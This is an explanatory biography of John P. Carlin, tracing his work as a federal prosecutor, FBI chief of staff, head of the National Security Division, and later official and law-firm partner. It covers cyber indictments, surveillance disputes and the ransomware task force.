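# John P. Carlin's career at the FBI, the Justice Department and Paul Weiss

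## How did Carlin become chief of staff to FBI Director Robert Mueller?

John P. Carlin, born in New York City in 1973, is an American lawyer who has spent most of his working life in the Justice Department, which prosecutes federal crimes, and in the FBI, which is part of that department. Under President Obama he headed the department's National Security Division, and for three months in 2021 he was acting Deputy Attorney General, the department's second-ranking official. He is now a partner at the law firm Paul, Weiss, where he has advised OpenAI on security. His posts, with their dates, are these:

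- 1999–2001: trial attorney, Tax Division, Justice Department
- 2001–2007: Assistant US Attorney (a federal prosecutor in a regional office), District of Columbia
- July 2007–January 2009: special counsel to the FBI director
- From January 2009: deputy chief of staff and counselor to the FBI director
- 2009–July 2011: chief of staff to the FBI director
- 2011–2013: principal deputy and chief of staff, National Security Division
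- March 2013–April 2014: acting head of the National Security Division
- April 2014–October 2016: Assistant Attorney General for National Security
- January 2017–January 2021: partner, Morrison & Foerster
- January–April 2021: acting Deputy Attorney General
- April 2021–September 2022: Principal Associate Deputy Attorney General
- Since October 2022: partner, Paul, Weiss

Carlin left the Justice Department in September 2022 and joined Paul, Weiss the following month, though some accounts incorrectly say he stayed in government until 2023.

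The Attorney General runs the Justice Department, and the Deputy Attorney General supervises its daily work, including that of the FBI. The FBI investigates but cannot charge anyone. Prosecutors do that, working either in the regional US Attorney's offices or in specialist divisions at headquarters. Congress created the National Security Division in 2006 to bring the department's terrorism and espionage prosecutors together with the lawyers who apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on requests to spy on suspected foreign agents and terrorists. The division helps the FBI and also checks it. In *Additional Prehearing Questions*, his written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Carlin (2014) described how the division's lawyers review national security investigations in the FBI's field offices, test the accuracy of surveillance applications and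 control the use of certain criminal statutes.

The Assistant Attorney General for National Security can approve or hold back surveillance requests and some kinds of charges. The Deputy Attorney General has authority over that official and over the FBI director. The Principal Associate Deputy Attorney General is the deputy's most senior aide and needs no Senate confirmation. The chief of staff to the FBI director runs the director's office. These last two posts carry a good deal of influence but little formal power, so it is hard to tell afterwards what their holders did.

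### A prosecutor in Washington

Carlin attended the Dalton School in Manhattan and graduated magna cum laude from Williams College in 1995. In 1999 he graduated from Harvard Law School, where he was articles editor of the *Harvard Journal on Legislation* and won a fellowship for graduates entering federal service. Heymann (2013), one of his Harvard professors, who wrote in support of his later nomination, had known Carlin since his first year of law school and had invited him back to teach classes.

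Carlin entered the Justice Department in 1999 through the Attorney General's Honors Program, which hires new law graduates. According to the FBI's *John P. Carlin Named as Deputy Chief of Staff and Counselor* (2009), he first prosecuted criminal cases in the Tax Division, then transferred to the US Attorney's Office in Washington in 2001. Senator Chuck Schumer gave the same order when he introduced Carlin at his January 2014 confirmation hearing, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Confirmation Hearings on Federal Appointments* (2017). The U.S. Department of Justice's *John P. Carlin* (2018) omits the Tax Division, so readers could mistake the Washington job for his first.

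Washington has no state prosecutor, so the US Attorney's Office there handles serious local crime as well as federal offenses. Carlin's caseload therefore included murders, which federal prosecutors in most of the country seldom handle. According to the FBI's *John Carlin*, an official biography from his time as special counsel, he started with homicide, sexual offenses and domestic violence, then moved on to white-collar crime: public corruption, tax and mortgage fraud, money laundering and election crimes. The only case the biography names is the prosecution of Mitchell Wade, a defense contractor who bribed Congressman Randall "Duke" Cunningham.

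Paul, Weiss says Carlin tried more than 40 cases to verdict. The FBI and the Justice Department gave no figure in their biographies of him. The firm's count is plausible, since it comes to about five trials a year over his eight years as a line prosecutor.

Computer crime was the part of this work that mattered most for what followed. The Justice Department's Computer Hacking and Intellectual Property program was a network of 240 specially trained prosecutors. They brought cases over hacking and the theft of intellectual property, and they advised and taught colleagues about digital evidence in other cases, such as ordinary fraud. Carlin belonged to the program in Washington, where he led his office's work on computer intrusions, spam, phishing, and copyright and trademark crime. He also served as the program's national coordinator. The FBI did not date that post or describe its duties, but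 he must have held it before July 2007. The job probably involved coordinating prosecutors more than directing them, because an Assistant US Attorney answers to the US Attorney of the district.

### In the director's office

Robert Mueller, who had become FBI director a week before the attacks of September 11, 2001, took Carlin on as special counsel in July 2007 to advise him on legal and policy questions about national security, cyber and criminal matters. Carlin had several years' experience with cyber and criminal matters but little visible experience in national security. In a letter to the Senate supporting Carlin, a former homeland security secretary, a former attorney general and nine other former officials likewise described him as focused on national security "since 2007" (Chertoff and Mukasey, 2013).

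Two later biographies, the Federalist Society's *John P. Carlin* and Lawdragon's *John P. Carlin*, credit him with top-level service in Republican as well as Democratic administrations. The Republican part of that claim rests on his first eighteen months at the FBI, when he was special counsel during George W. Bush's presidency. Before that he was a trial prosecutor, and he spent nearly all of Donald Trump's first term in private practice. The claim has some basis, because the FBI included the special counsel in its list of executives, but he had no division to run.

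An FBI list published in January 2009 names Lisa Monaco as Mueller's chief of staff. Monaco left that month for a post in the Deputy Attorney General's office. On January 30 the FBI announced that Mueller had appointed Carlin deputy chief of staff and counselor. Mueller cited Carlin's record as "both a criminal prosecutor and a legal and policy advisor". Carlin was to lead priority projects, advise the director and help the chief of staff run the director's office day to day.

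Carlin moved up from deputy to chief of staff after January 30, 2009, probably within that year, but the exact day is unknown. The January 30 announcement rules out an earlier date because it describes him as working alongside an unnamed chief of staff. DeRosa (2014), who became legal adviser to the National Security Council in early 2009, remembered that Carlin was already "Chief of Staff and Senior Counsel" when they met at that time. She was writing five years later, in a letter of support, and may have combined two of his titles, but her memory fits with Monaco's departure.

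Carlin's path to the job was not unusual. Aaron Zebley, who succeeded him as chief of staff, had also been an Assistant US Attorney, then special counsel to Mueller, then deputy chief of staff. Mueller seems to have brought in prosecutors as advisers and promoted the ones he trusted.

The FBI director's chief of staff controls which papers and people reach the director and which projects get his attention, and follows up on whether the rest of the Bureau carries out his decisions. The chief of staff does not command the agents. In January 2009, the National Security Branch, the Counterterrorism Division and the Cyber Division each had its own head, and a deputy director ranked above them.

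The fullest account of Carlin at work comes from Murphy (2013), a former deputy director of the FBI who dealt with him daily for several years. Murphy recalled that Carlin sat in on the morning intelligence briefings for the FBI director and the Attorney General, worked with other intelligence agencies and foreign partners on terrorism threats, and was "involved" in "nearly every major National Security decision" of recent years. Murphy was well placed to know, but he was writing a recommendation. He named no decision and did not separate Carlin's time at the FBI from his later time at the Justice Department. Being "involved" could mean anything from shaping the outcome to making sure that the right people were in the room. In their letter, Chertoff, Mukasey and the others credited Carlin with supervising prosecutors and agents on sensitive cases in his leadership posts at the FBI and the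 National Security Division, but they also named no case and did not separate the two jobs.

Murphy added that Carlin kept politics out of national security operations. Carlin also cited his time as Mueller's chief of staff when Senator Chuck Grassley asked whether his close relationships with White House officials would compromise him. Carlin (2014) replied in *Questions for the Record* that the job had helped him understand the importance of "appropriate independence". Neither he nor Murphy gave an example.

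### The Bureau's change, and Carlin's part in it

Carlin told senators that during his years at the FBI, the Bureau changed from a law enforcement agency into a "threat-based, intelligence-driven national security organization". He did not define the phrase, but the rest of his testimony makes its meaning clear enough. In traditional police work, agents and prosecutors respond to a crime and count a conviction as success. An intelligence-driven agency tries to prevent the crime. It gathers information about a threat, such as a group that may be planning an attack, and uses that information to decide where to send its agents. Prosecution is then one of several ways to stop the threat. This approach requires intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share what they know, and Carlin pointed out that Congress had removed legal and structural barriers that used to keep them apart.

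The change also caused problems. The Justice Department's inspector general criticized how the FBI had used national security letters, which demand records such as telephone or bank data without a judge's approval. Carlin told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the FBI and the National Security Division responded with new rules on grounds and paperwork, steps to reduce human error, and reviews after the fact. He presented this as a lesson the institutions had learned and did not claim the reforms as his own.

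The timing limits how much of the larger change can be credited to Carlin. The change began after September 2001, when he was new to the US Attorney's Office in Washington, where he spent most of the next six years trying cases. Congress had already created the National Security Division by the time he reached the FBI. He joined a reorganization that Mueller had been leading for almost six years, and he helped keep it going for four more.

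Descriptions of Carlin's role in the Bureau's evolution vary. In his written *Statement for the Record of John P. Carlin*, Carlin (2014) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he had worked with the lawyers, policymakers and leaders who helped the Bureau to evolve. Speaking to the committee the same day, he said that he had helped too, working with Mueller. The Justice Department's later biography says he "helped lead" the evolution. The evidence best supports the written statement, the most modest of the three, because it shows that he was close to the director through four years of the change but does not tie any particular reform to him.

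The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2015), the record of a February 2014 hearing, offers some evidence of how much Carlin knew about the Bureau's work. Senator Ron Wyden asked him about a January 2010 inspector general's report on an arrangement by which telephone companies answered FBI requests for records almost at once. Carlin was working in Mueller's office when the report came out, very likely as chief of staff. He replied that he was "not totally familiar" with its details and did not know whether the arrangement still existed. The answer proves little by itself, since four years had passed and a nominee has reasons to be careful, but it does count against the idea that he was involved in everything as chief of staff.

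Carlin left the FBI in the summer of 2011. According to a blog post, *FBI Director Mueller Appoints Zebley Chief of Staff* (2011), the Senate confirmed Mueller for a further term on July 27, Mueller named Zebley as the new chief of staff, and on July 28 he wrote in an email that Carlin's "talents and judgment will be missed". The post contains errors, such as calling Carlin the US Attorney for the District of Columbia when he had been an assistant US attorney there. But Lengel, in *FBI Director Mueller Picks Aaron Zebley as New Chief of Staff*, reported the same succession, relying on the website Main Justice, and Senate records show Carlin at the National Security Division in 2011. He had been at the FBI for four years, at most two and a half of them as chief of staff. His new superior was Monaco, who had just become Assistant Attorney General for National Security and had been Mueller's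 chief of staff when Carlin was special counsel.

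## What did Carlin do as head of the National Security Division?

Carlin joined the National Security Division in 2011 as Monaco's principal deputy and chief of staff. That fall the division's leaders formed a group to plan for future threats, especially hacking by foreign governments. On the group's advice, they created the National Security Cyber Specialists network in 2012. The network trained prosecutors in every US Attorney's office to work on state-backed hacking and had them search intelligence files with the FBI for cases they could bring. Carlin told senators that he had helped lead this change. His claim is plausible because the network looks much like the computer-crime program he had once coordinated, although Monaco was in charge of the division.

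Monaco moved to the White House in March 2013 as President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, and Carlin became acting head of the division.

### Confirmation and surveillance law

Carlin appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee on February 25, 2014, eight months after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, exposed the scale of American electronic surveillance. Intelligence Community News' *Top intelligence nominees for DoJ and DHS questioned at Senate confirmation hearing* (2014) called the hearing "largely courteous and civil", but the committee's written questions were more demanding.

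In his opening statement, Carlin called the division a "bridge" between the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department. Its lawyers were to make sure that the agencies considered every lawful way of stopping a threat and stayed within the law. In his written answers, Carlin said the division supervised all surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It did not oversee what the National Security Agency (NSA) did under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order covering intelligence work outside that act. It also had no statutory authority over the cyber operations of the NSA or the military's Cyber Command, but it took part in legal discussions about them and helped write the rules for handling Americans' information.

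One question was what prosecutors should tell criminal defendants about surveillance used in their cases. One part of the surveillance act requires the government to get a court order for each target, while another, Section 702, lets it collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual orders. A message collected under Section 702 can help the FBI get an individual order, which can then produce evidence for a trial. Carlin said the department had recently concluded that such evidence could count as "derived from" both kinds of surveillance, so prosecutors should tell the defendant about both. He also said the department had always notified defendants when it understood the law to require it. Both statements can be true, but the second understates how much the department's practice changed.

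On other matters he mostly repeated positions that Obama had announced in January. The administration would end the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records in its existing form. It would publish more of the surveillance court's opinions and let outside lawyers argue before the court in significant cases. Carlin added that these lawyers should give independent views and not have to take a particular side. He would not promise to give the committee the Justice Department's internal legal opinions on intelligence work, because another office wrote them.

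The Senate confirmed Carlin in April 2014 by 99 votes to 1 (Clemens, 2016, *DOJ National Security Division Lead John Carlin to Leave Agency*).

### The all-tools approach

Carlin's main idea was to treat state-backed hacking the way the government had come to treat terrorism. Investigators would first establish who was responsible. Officials would then choose the response most likely to stop that attacker, whether prosecution, sanctions, diplomacy, an operation to shut down the attacker's computers, or some combination. He called this the all-tools approach and set it out in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2016. According to the abstract, printed in beSpacific's *Detect, Disrupt, Deter*, the article covered the department's progress in tracing attacks to their source and how the government could use that knowledge to deter, disrupt and defend against them.

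The best-known use of the approach came a few weeks after his confirmation, on May 19, 2014, when the department announced that a grand jury in western Pennsylvania had indicted five officers of Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. These were the first American charges against known state actors for hacking. The Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists 31 counts against each man. One was for conspiracy, and 28 were for breaking into computers, trying to damage them and misusing other people's identities. The other two were for economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

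Prosecutors named six victims: Westinghouse, SolarWorld, US Steel, Allegheny Technologies, Alcoa and the United Steelworkers union. They alleged that:

- in 2010 one officer stole Westinghouse's designs for pipes in nuclear power plants while the company was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned firm that was its partner in building them;
- in 2012 another took thousands of SolarWorld's files, including its costs and its lawyers' advice on a trade dispute, at about the time the US government found that Chinese firms were selling solar products below fair value;
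- the same man stole emails about trade strategy from senior staff of the steelworkers' union;
- a third built a secret database of "intelligence" on the iron and steel industries for a state-owned company.

The case took the FBI about a year to build, Carlin said three days later in a speech printed in Brookings' *Tackling Emergency National Security Threats Through Law Enforcement* (2014). The division brought in prosecutors from Wisconsin, New York and Georgia. A prosecutor has to prove which person was at the keyboard, while an intelligence analyst may need to know only which country is behind an intrusion. Carlin would not describe the FBI's methods, but he said investigators could narrow down who had taken a document if they knew which competitor would want it at that moment.

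### Why charge people who would probably never be arrested?

The department published the five officers' names and displayed "wanted" posters with their photographs, as *Attribution by Indictment* describes. It could instead have kept the indictment sealed and hoped that one of them would travel abroad. China does not hand over its officers for trial in America, and none of the five has appeared in court.

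In a speech at Harvard Law School in December 2015, Carlin gave three reasons for going public with hacking cases. The first was deterrence, because a named hacker risks arrest abroad and loses the anonymity that makes him useful to an employer. The second was that publicity shows victims the government takes their losses seriously and warns other companies. The third, which he thought most important, was that other officials can use evidence strong enough for court. The Treasury can use it to justify sanctions, and diplomats can present it to a foreign government. China had earlier challenged the United States to produce evidence of hacking that would stand up in court.

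Benjamin Wittes, who questioned Carlin at Brookings, suggested that an indictment with no prospect of an arrest was "a form of very sophisticated legal PR". Carlin disagreed, saying that the department's rules did not allow prosecutors to bring a case unless they believed they could prove it to a jury, and that he hoped to do so. He pointed to terrorism suspects who had come to trial more than a decade after their crimes. Declining to charge the officers, he argued, would give them a "free pass" that no ordinary criminal gang would get.

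The comparison with terrorism is weak because Britain had extradited one of Carlin's examples, the preacher Abu Hamza al-Masri, while the Chinese officers worked for the state that was sheltering them. A trial would also have been difficult. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had served in the Bush Justice Department, wrote the day after the announcement that it would be very hard to prove the charges without revealing how the United States spied on China.

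Wittes also asked whether only the United States would accept this line between acceptable and criminal spying. The United States spies on foreign companies too, but says it does so for national security and not to help its own firms. Wittes asked why China couldn't count the health of its companies as national security. Carlin answered that no country he knew of publicly defended stealing from private companies to benefit their competitors, and that China had denied the conduct without trying to justify it. That is a fair point about the pipe designs, but it is less convincing for the union's emails, since a government might want to know an opponent's trade strategy for its own negotiations.

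Some critics thought the government would do better to strengthen defenses. Carlin agreed that defenses mattered but did not think they could be enough, because a defender has to protect every weak point all the time against an attacker who has to succeed only once.

### Did Chinese commercial hacking fall?

It fell for a while. China's foreign ministry dismissed the charges as absurd. In June 2014, at the request of the United States, Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had helped military hackers steal data on American military aircraft. In April 2015, Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that knowingly used stolen secrets. That August, the *Washington Post* reported that officials were preparing sanctions against China. In September, Obama and President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly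 support the hacking of trade secrets to help its companies. The G20 governments made a similar pledge in November.

Hinck and Maurer's *Persistent Enforcement* (2020) cited security companies that saw a significant drop in Chinese thefts from American firms after the agreement. By late 2017 and early 2018, researchers were reporting that the thefts had increased again, and some thought the work had moved from the army to China's civilian intelligence service. In December 2018, the United States charged two people linked to that service over a twelve-year hacking campaign and formally accused China of breaking the agreement. Hinck and Maurer concluded that the 2014 charges had helped bring about the agreement, but that the threat of further charges was not enough to make China keep it.

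It is hard to say how much of the drop was due to the indictment. Sixteen months passed between the charges and the agreement, and the sanctions threat came just before the summit. Carlin himself mentioned rumors of "additional costs" when he told the story at Harvard. Hinck and Maurer reported that Chinese officials took Su Bin's arrest even more seriously than the indictment, but their source was Carlin's later book. The sequence fits his claim that several kinds of pressure work better together, but it offers much less support for the idea that naming hackers deters them.

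Opinions of the strategy have depended heavily on when people gave them. In June 2016, during the lull, *Detect, Disrupt, Deter*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies' notice of a talk by Carlin, called the indictment "perhaps the most effective cyber-deterrent action" the country had taken. Two and a half years later, Goldsmith and Robert Williams took the opposite view in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (2018). After another set of charges, Williams wrote in Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers* that the policy looked like "a spectacular failure" as deterrence.

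The two sides were partly judging different things. As the Carnegie Endowment (2019) noted, Carlin defended charges as one part of a package, while Goldsmith and Williams asked whether the charging strategy had stopped the theft. By that test, the critics have the stronger argument. Hinck and Maurer counted 24 cases against 93 foreigners since 2014, including some over online influence operations, and police had arrested only 6% of the people charged. Hinck and Maurer still saw the charges as useful for disrupting hackers, exposing their methods and rallying allies.

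### Sony, Boston and foreign investment

The division used the same approach against other countries. In March 2016 the department published charges against seven Iranians over attacks on American banks and a dam in New York State, and against members of a pro-government Syrian hacking group.

In late 2014, hackers destroyed Sony Pictures' computer systems, released the film studio's internal data and threatened its employees. Carlin's division investigated the attack with the FBI, which publicly blamed North Korea within weeks. The United States imposed sanctions less than two months after the attack, but prosecutors did not charge an individual North Korean until 2018, after Carlin had left. Carlin thought the case showed why identifying the attacker mattered even when no one was charged, because the Treasury could act once the FBI had established who was responsible.

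Carlin had a supervisory role in the Boston Marathon bombing case. The bombing took place on April 15, 2013, about a month after he became acting head of the division. The division's 46 counterterrorism lawyers oversaw terrorism prosecutions nationally and worked on them with the local US Attorney's office. A grand jury indicted Dzhokhar Tsarnaev on 30 counts that June. Attorney General Eric Holder decided in January 2014 to seek the death penalty, and a jury convicted Tsarnaev in 2015.

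The division also handled the Justice Department's part in CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments in American businesses for security risks. Carlin was responsible for that work as division head, but the reviews are confidential and his influence on any particular deal is unknown.

### Bringing in company executives

The all-tools approach depended on companies, because investigators cannot trace a break-in that nobody reports. While still acting head, Carlin (2014) told a business law audience in *Acting Assistant Attorney General for National Security John P. Carlin Delivers Remarks* that working with private companies was among the division's most important work. He started a nationwide campaign to persuade senior executives to treat hacking as their own concern, not just their technical staff's.

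Carlin testified under oath in 2017 that companies had practical reasons to keep quiet (House Intelligence Committee, *Interview of John Carlin*, 2017). When he was a young prosecutor, investigators might seize the server a business ran on. Executives also feared that anything they gave the FBI would reach regulators or customers' lawyers. Many companies therefore hired a private security firm through their own lawyers and let it deal with the government. Carlin accepted this arrangement and thought one such firm, Mandiant, had helped with the case against the Chinese officers. Some companies asked for a "friendly" subpoena, a formal demand for records they were willing to hand over anyway, because it made the information more likely to stay private.

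The government tried to remove some of the obstacles. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law did not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. The next month the department published advice telling network operators which data they could lawfully share with the government. The FBI gave companies more than three dozen classified briefings in a year. Carlin believed that attitudes had improved, but he told the committee in 2017 that most private victims still did not come forward.

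### Departure and the House interview

Carlin left the department on October 15, 2016, and his deputy, Mary McCord, took over as acting head. Three weeks later Donald Trump won the presidential election, during which Russian hackers had stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails.

The House Intelligence Committee questioned Carlin about Russia on July 27, 2017 (PBS, *Read newly released Russia probe transcripts from the House Intelligence Committee*). He appeared voluntarily, and the committee released the transcript in 2020.

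Carlin criticized the government's response to the Russian operation, and in part the system he had built, telling the committee, "We didn't do enough fast enough." An FBI agent had warned the Democratic National Committee in August or September 2015 that hackers were in its network. Carlin was not sure anyone in his division knew at the time. He had certainly heard by the spring of 2016, and by July he was sure Russia was responsible, but the government did not say so publicly until October 7. He thought the administration had hesitated because anything it did would look political. Officials also had to amend the 2015 sanctions order, which was written for attacks on critical infrastructure and economic espionage, to cover election interference. He suggested that Congress require career officials to report regularly on foreign interference, and that the government announce in advance that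 it would retaliate.

Republican members were more interested in Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser whom the FBI had put under surveillance. The application to the surveillance court relied partly on research by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, which the Clinton campaign and the Democratic Party had helped to fund. In a memorandum released in February 2018, the committee's Republican majority alleged that officials had concealed this funding from the court.

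Three officials could approve such an application: the Attorney General, the Deputy Attorney General and Carlin, who normally signed most of them. He remembered that Stuart Evans, who ran the division's intelligence office, had come to him concerned that the target had links to a presidential campaign and that a source had links to the other side. Carlin agreed that the application needed extra scrutiny and raised it with Andrew McCabe, the FBI's deputy director. The FBI replied that other evidence had supported the source's earlier information. Carlin did not recall reading or signing the application, and he warned several times that news reports might have influenced his memory. When Representative Trey Gowdy told him the date it was signed, Carlin said he had already left.

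The court approved the application on October 21, 2016, six days after Carlin left. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in that application and its three renewals. In one of them, the FBI had overstated how far other evidence supported Steele's past work, the subject of the reassurance Carlin remembered. The inspector general found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to seek the surveillance, but he did not find the FBI's explanations for the errors satisfactory.

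## What did Carlin do at Morrison & Foerster and on his return to the Justice Department?

Carlin became a partner at Morrison & Foerster, an international law firm, in January 2017, three months after leaving the National Security Division. He chaired its global risk and crisis management group. Morrison & Foerster (2021) said the group guided clients through hacking, national security threats, criminal investigations, unsafe products and misconduct at work. By 2018, he was also co-chairing the firm's national security practice, according to Morrison & Foerster's *John Carlin Authors Dawn of the Code War*.

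Carlin was now advising, as a lawyer, the kind of company he used to ask for help. Six months into this work, in July 2017, he told the House Intelligence Committee that companies often dealt with the government through their lawyers after a break-in.

The firm hired several people with backgrounds similar to Carlin's. Robert Litt, who had been the top lawyer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, joined in 2017, as did David Newman, who had worked in the leadership of the National Security Division and at the White House. Alex Iftimie, a former deputy chief of staff in Carlin's old division, followed in 2019. Iftimie advised companies on issues ranging from ransomware to espionage by foreign governments, which gives some idea of the group's work. The firm did not name the clients.

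Carlin also chaired the cybersecurity and technology program of the Aspen Institute, a policy organization in Washington, where executives, officials and journalists met to discuss digital threats and develop policies to address them. He wrote a book with the program's executive director, Garrett Graff, a journalist who had covered national security. According to his Federalist Society biography, Carlin was one of the first fellows of a homeland security project at Harvard's Belfer Center, and the National Governors Association invited him to speak about cybersecurity at its winter 2017 meeting.

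### *Dawn of the Code War*

PublicAffairs published the book in October 2018. Carlin and Graff argued that the United States was in the early stages of a "Code War" with China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and online criminals, and that neither politicians nor the public had noticed. They called Russia's interference in the 2016 election "our first true cyber Pearl Harbor".

Their main image, quoted at length in *New book by former DOJ national security chief Carlin...* (Miller, 2018), was a straw house with a wolf at the door. In this image, Americans kept moving more of their lives into a house that could not protect them. Catching the wolf would not be enough, because another would come, so the country had to chase off attackers and build a stronger house.

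In government, Carlin had argued that defenses alone could not stop hackers. In the book, he conceded that punishing hackers could not make up for insecure technology. He still believed that investigators could solve many attacks, "sometimes even most", given enough persistence and resources.

In an interview with Miller, Carlin proposed that every state keep paper ballots as a backup. He also suggested that makers of internet-connected household devices could label them as meeting a basic security standard, much as appliances carry energy labels. Where a failure could kill people, as with self-driving cars, he thought the government might have to make security compulsory. He repeated his call for an advance warning of retaliation for election interference.

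Most reviewers liked *Dawn of the Code War*. Library Journal found it "difficult to put down", and Kirkus Reviews called it smart but sometimes overwrought. Writing for a privacy group in *EPIC Book Review*, Kyriakides (2019) agreed with Carlin that the country had built its networks without much thought for security and was trying to catch up. She considered naming and prosecuting foreign hackers necessary but not sufficient.

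The most critical review came from Mark Peters, a retired Air Force officer, in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. Peters recommended the book to beginners but thought other authors had covered the subject better. He also had trouble finding out what Carlin had done. A chapter on a Russian hacker known as "Slavik", for example, described nothing Carlin had done.

That is a serious weakness in a book by a former official, and the book therefore doesn't settle many of the questions about his time at the FBI. Another of Peters's complaints is less fair. He observed that barely half of federal agencies met basic security requirements after a 90-day push in 2015, and connected this with Carlin's ten years of work on the problem. Carlin's job was to investigate and prosecute hackers, and he did not run other agencies' networks.

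### Acting Deputy Attorney General

When Joe Biden became president on January 20, 2021, the Senate had not yet confirmed Merrick Garland as Attorney General or Lisa Monaco as his deputy. The White House's *President Joe Biden Announces Acting Federal Agency Leadership* (2021) lists Monty Wilkinson, a career official, as the department's acting head. Carlin became acting Deputy Attorney General the same day.

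Morrison & Foerster announced that Carlin would lead the Deputy Attorney General's office until the Senate confirmed Monaco and then become her Principal Associate Deputy Attorney General. He had been her principal deputy at the National Security Division, which probably helps explain the choice. Newman went with him to handle national security, cybersecurity and crisis management.

The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, objected to the number of acting officials who came from big law firms, and named Carlin as one of them. The concern was reasonable because he would soon be overseeing corporate prosecutions, although his speeches that year called for more such prosecutions.

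Carlin returned to the Justice Department two weeks after a crowd of Trump supporters attacked the Capitol. He had to pass through checkpoints with an armed escort to reach the building, and he found soldiers in its hallways. His first briefing was about the attack. In late February, he said in *Acting Deputy Attorney General John Carlin Delivers Remarks on Domestic Terrorism* that he was getting updates on the investigation at least daily and that prosecutors had charged more than 300 people.

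Carlin called domestic terrorism his top priority and promised to treat it much as the department had treated foreign terrorism, with the all-tools approach and an emphasis on preventing violence. He convened the Domestic Terrorism Executive Committee, a group of agencies that dated from the Oklahoma City bombing. He said the department would soon issue guidance to help the National Security Division track every case connected to domestic terrorism, since information from one district might save lives in another. He promised the FBI would investigate people only for violence and other crimes, never for their beliefs.

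Reporters and commentators have since argued that the department was too slow to examine Donald Trump's associates. In February 2021 J.P. Cooney, a prosecutor in Washington, proposed a task force to look for links between the rioters and people close to Trump, such as his adviser Roger Stone. According to the *Washington Post*'s *For More Than a Year, FBI Resisted Opening Probe into Trump's Role* (2023), Michael Sherwin, the acting US attorney, Paul Abbate, the FBI's deputy director, and senior Justice Department officials stopped the plan as premature. Other published accounts name Matthew Axelrod, a department official. Aaron Davis, one of the *Post*'s reporters, said in Fresh Air's *Why the DOJ's cases against Trump for election interference never came to a jury* that Biden's "interim team" had pushed back. Carlin belonged to that team, but Davis did not name him, and his rank alone does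 not show that he took part in the decision. Garland and Monaco then continued to start with the rioters and work upward. Roberts's *Justice Delayed* (2026) noted that it took 391 days from the attack to convene a grand jury on the wider scheme. In the department's defense, Garland said that prosecutors were "laying a foundation" and would pursue those responsible "at any level". Sherwin and the head of the FBI's Washington office had also thought that Cooney lacked evidence of a likely crime by Stone, and that investigating Stone for his associations would look political. CNN's *FBI slowed investigation into Trump's role in January 6 for fear of appearing political* (2023) judged that the delay had not significantly hampered prosecutors, and emptywheel's *The WaPo Shows There Should Be More Scrutiny of Steve D'Antuono* (2023) complained that the *Post* had left out early steps such as the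 seizure of Rudy Giuliani's phones in April 2021. The delay looks more harmful now than it did in 2023, because Trump won reelection before any trial.

### The ransomware task force

On April 20, 2021, the day the Senate confirmed Monaco, Carlin sent the department's staff a memo creating the Ransomware and Digital Extortion Task Force. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so the attacker can demand payment. Carlin wrote that 2020 had been the worst year so far for ransomware, with demands averaging more than $100,000. He put the damage from ransomware and other digital extortion in the billions of dollars. Criminals were also attacking hospitals, utilities and city networks, which put health and safety at risk.

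The task force included the FBI, the Criminal, National Security and Civil Divisions, and the office that supports US Attorneys, according to TechTarget's *DOJ creates ransomware task force to combat digital extortion*. The National Security Division belonged on it because some governments protected the criminals. Tucker (2021) reported in *U.S. takes new aim at ransomware after most costly year* that the week before, the Treasury had accused Russian intelligence of recruiting criminal hackers and giving them a safe place to work.

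Carlin wanted prosecutors and agents to have more training, share leads with each other and look for links between criminals and foreign governments. He also wanted them to pursue both ransomware gangs and the services they depended on, and to encourage victims to come forward. He described this as part of the all-tools approach. These were mostly aims, and Monaco supplied the detailed rules six weeks later.

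In May, hackers working from Russia shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast. The shutdown lasted several days and caused panic buying and local shortages. Monaco's memo of June 3, the Department of Justice's *Guidance Regarding Investigations and Cases Related to Ransomware and Digital Extortion* (2021), told prosecutors to:

- notify the department's computer crime section and a national coordinator when they opened a ransomware investigation, and again after any significant development, such as a charge, plea or sentence;
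- report any ransomware attack they learned of in their district, even if they had no case open;
- send an urgent report about the most serious attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure or a city government;
- coordinate their public statements with the computer crime section and the other offices involved.

The rules also covered investigations of businesses that gangs use, including some cryptocurrency exchanges, online markets for stolen passwords, and hosting companies that shelter criminals. If prosecutors in Ohio and Texas were pursuing the same gang without knowing it, the computer crime section could put them in touch.

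"We've used this model around terrorism before but never with ransomware," Carlin told Reuters for *US to give ransomware hacks similar priority as terrorism, official says*. The article still called him acting deputy, although Monaco had taken over in April. The model was close to the one he had announced for domestic terrorism in February and also resembled the computer-crime program he had once coordinated.

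Central tracking could help investigators identify who was behind a group of attacks, but it could not bring anyone in Russia to court. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Efforts to Counter Ransomware* (2021) raised that problem and asked whether the department had enough staff and money, and whether strong encryption would keep investigators from the evidence. Recovering the money was sometimes easier than arresting the hackers. In June the department seized $2.3 million in cryptocurrency from the Colonial ransom, nearly half of what the company said it had paid.

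### Corporate crime

Carlin's best-documented work under Monaco was on corporate crime, which the deputy attorney general's office had long handled. In *Deputy AG Lisa Monaco Speaks on DOJ's New Approaches to Corporate Crime*, Monaco recalled that Attorney General Edward Levi had assigned the problem to his deputy in the 1970s.

Carlin gave the fullest account of his views to a conference of business-crime lawyers on October 5, 2021. He told them that "prosecution is not success" (Carlin, 2021, *John Carlin on stepping up DOJ corporate enforcement*). He said success meant preventing the crime, and that he would be glad if companies obeyed the law and prosecutors had fewer cases. He had made the same point about terrorism in February.

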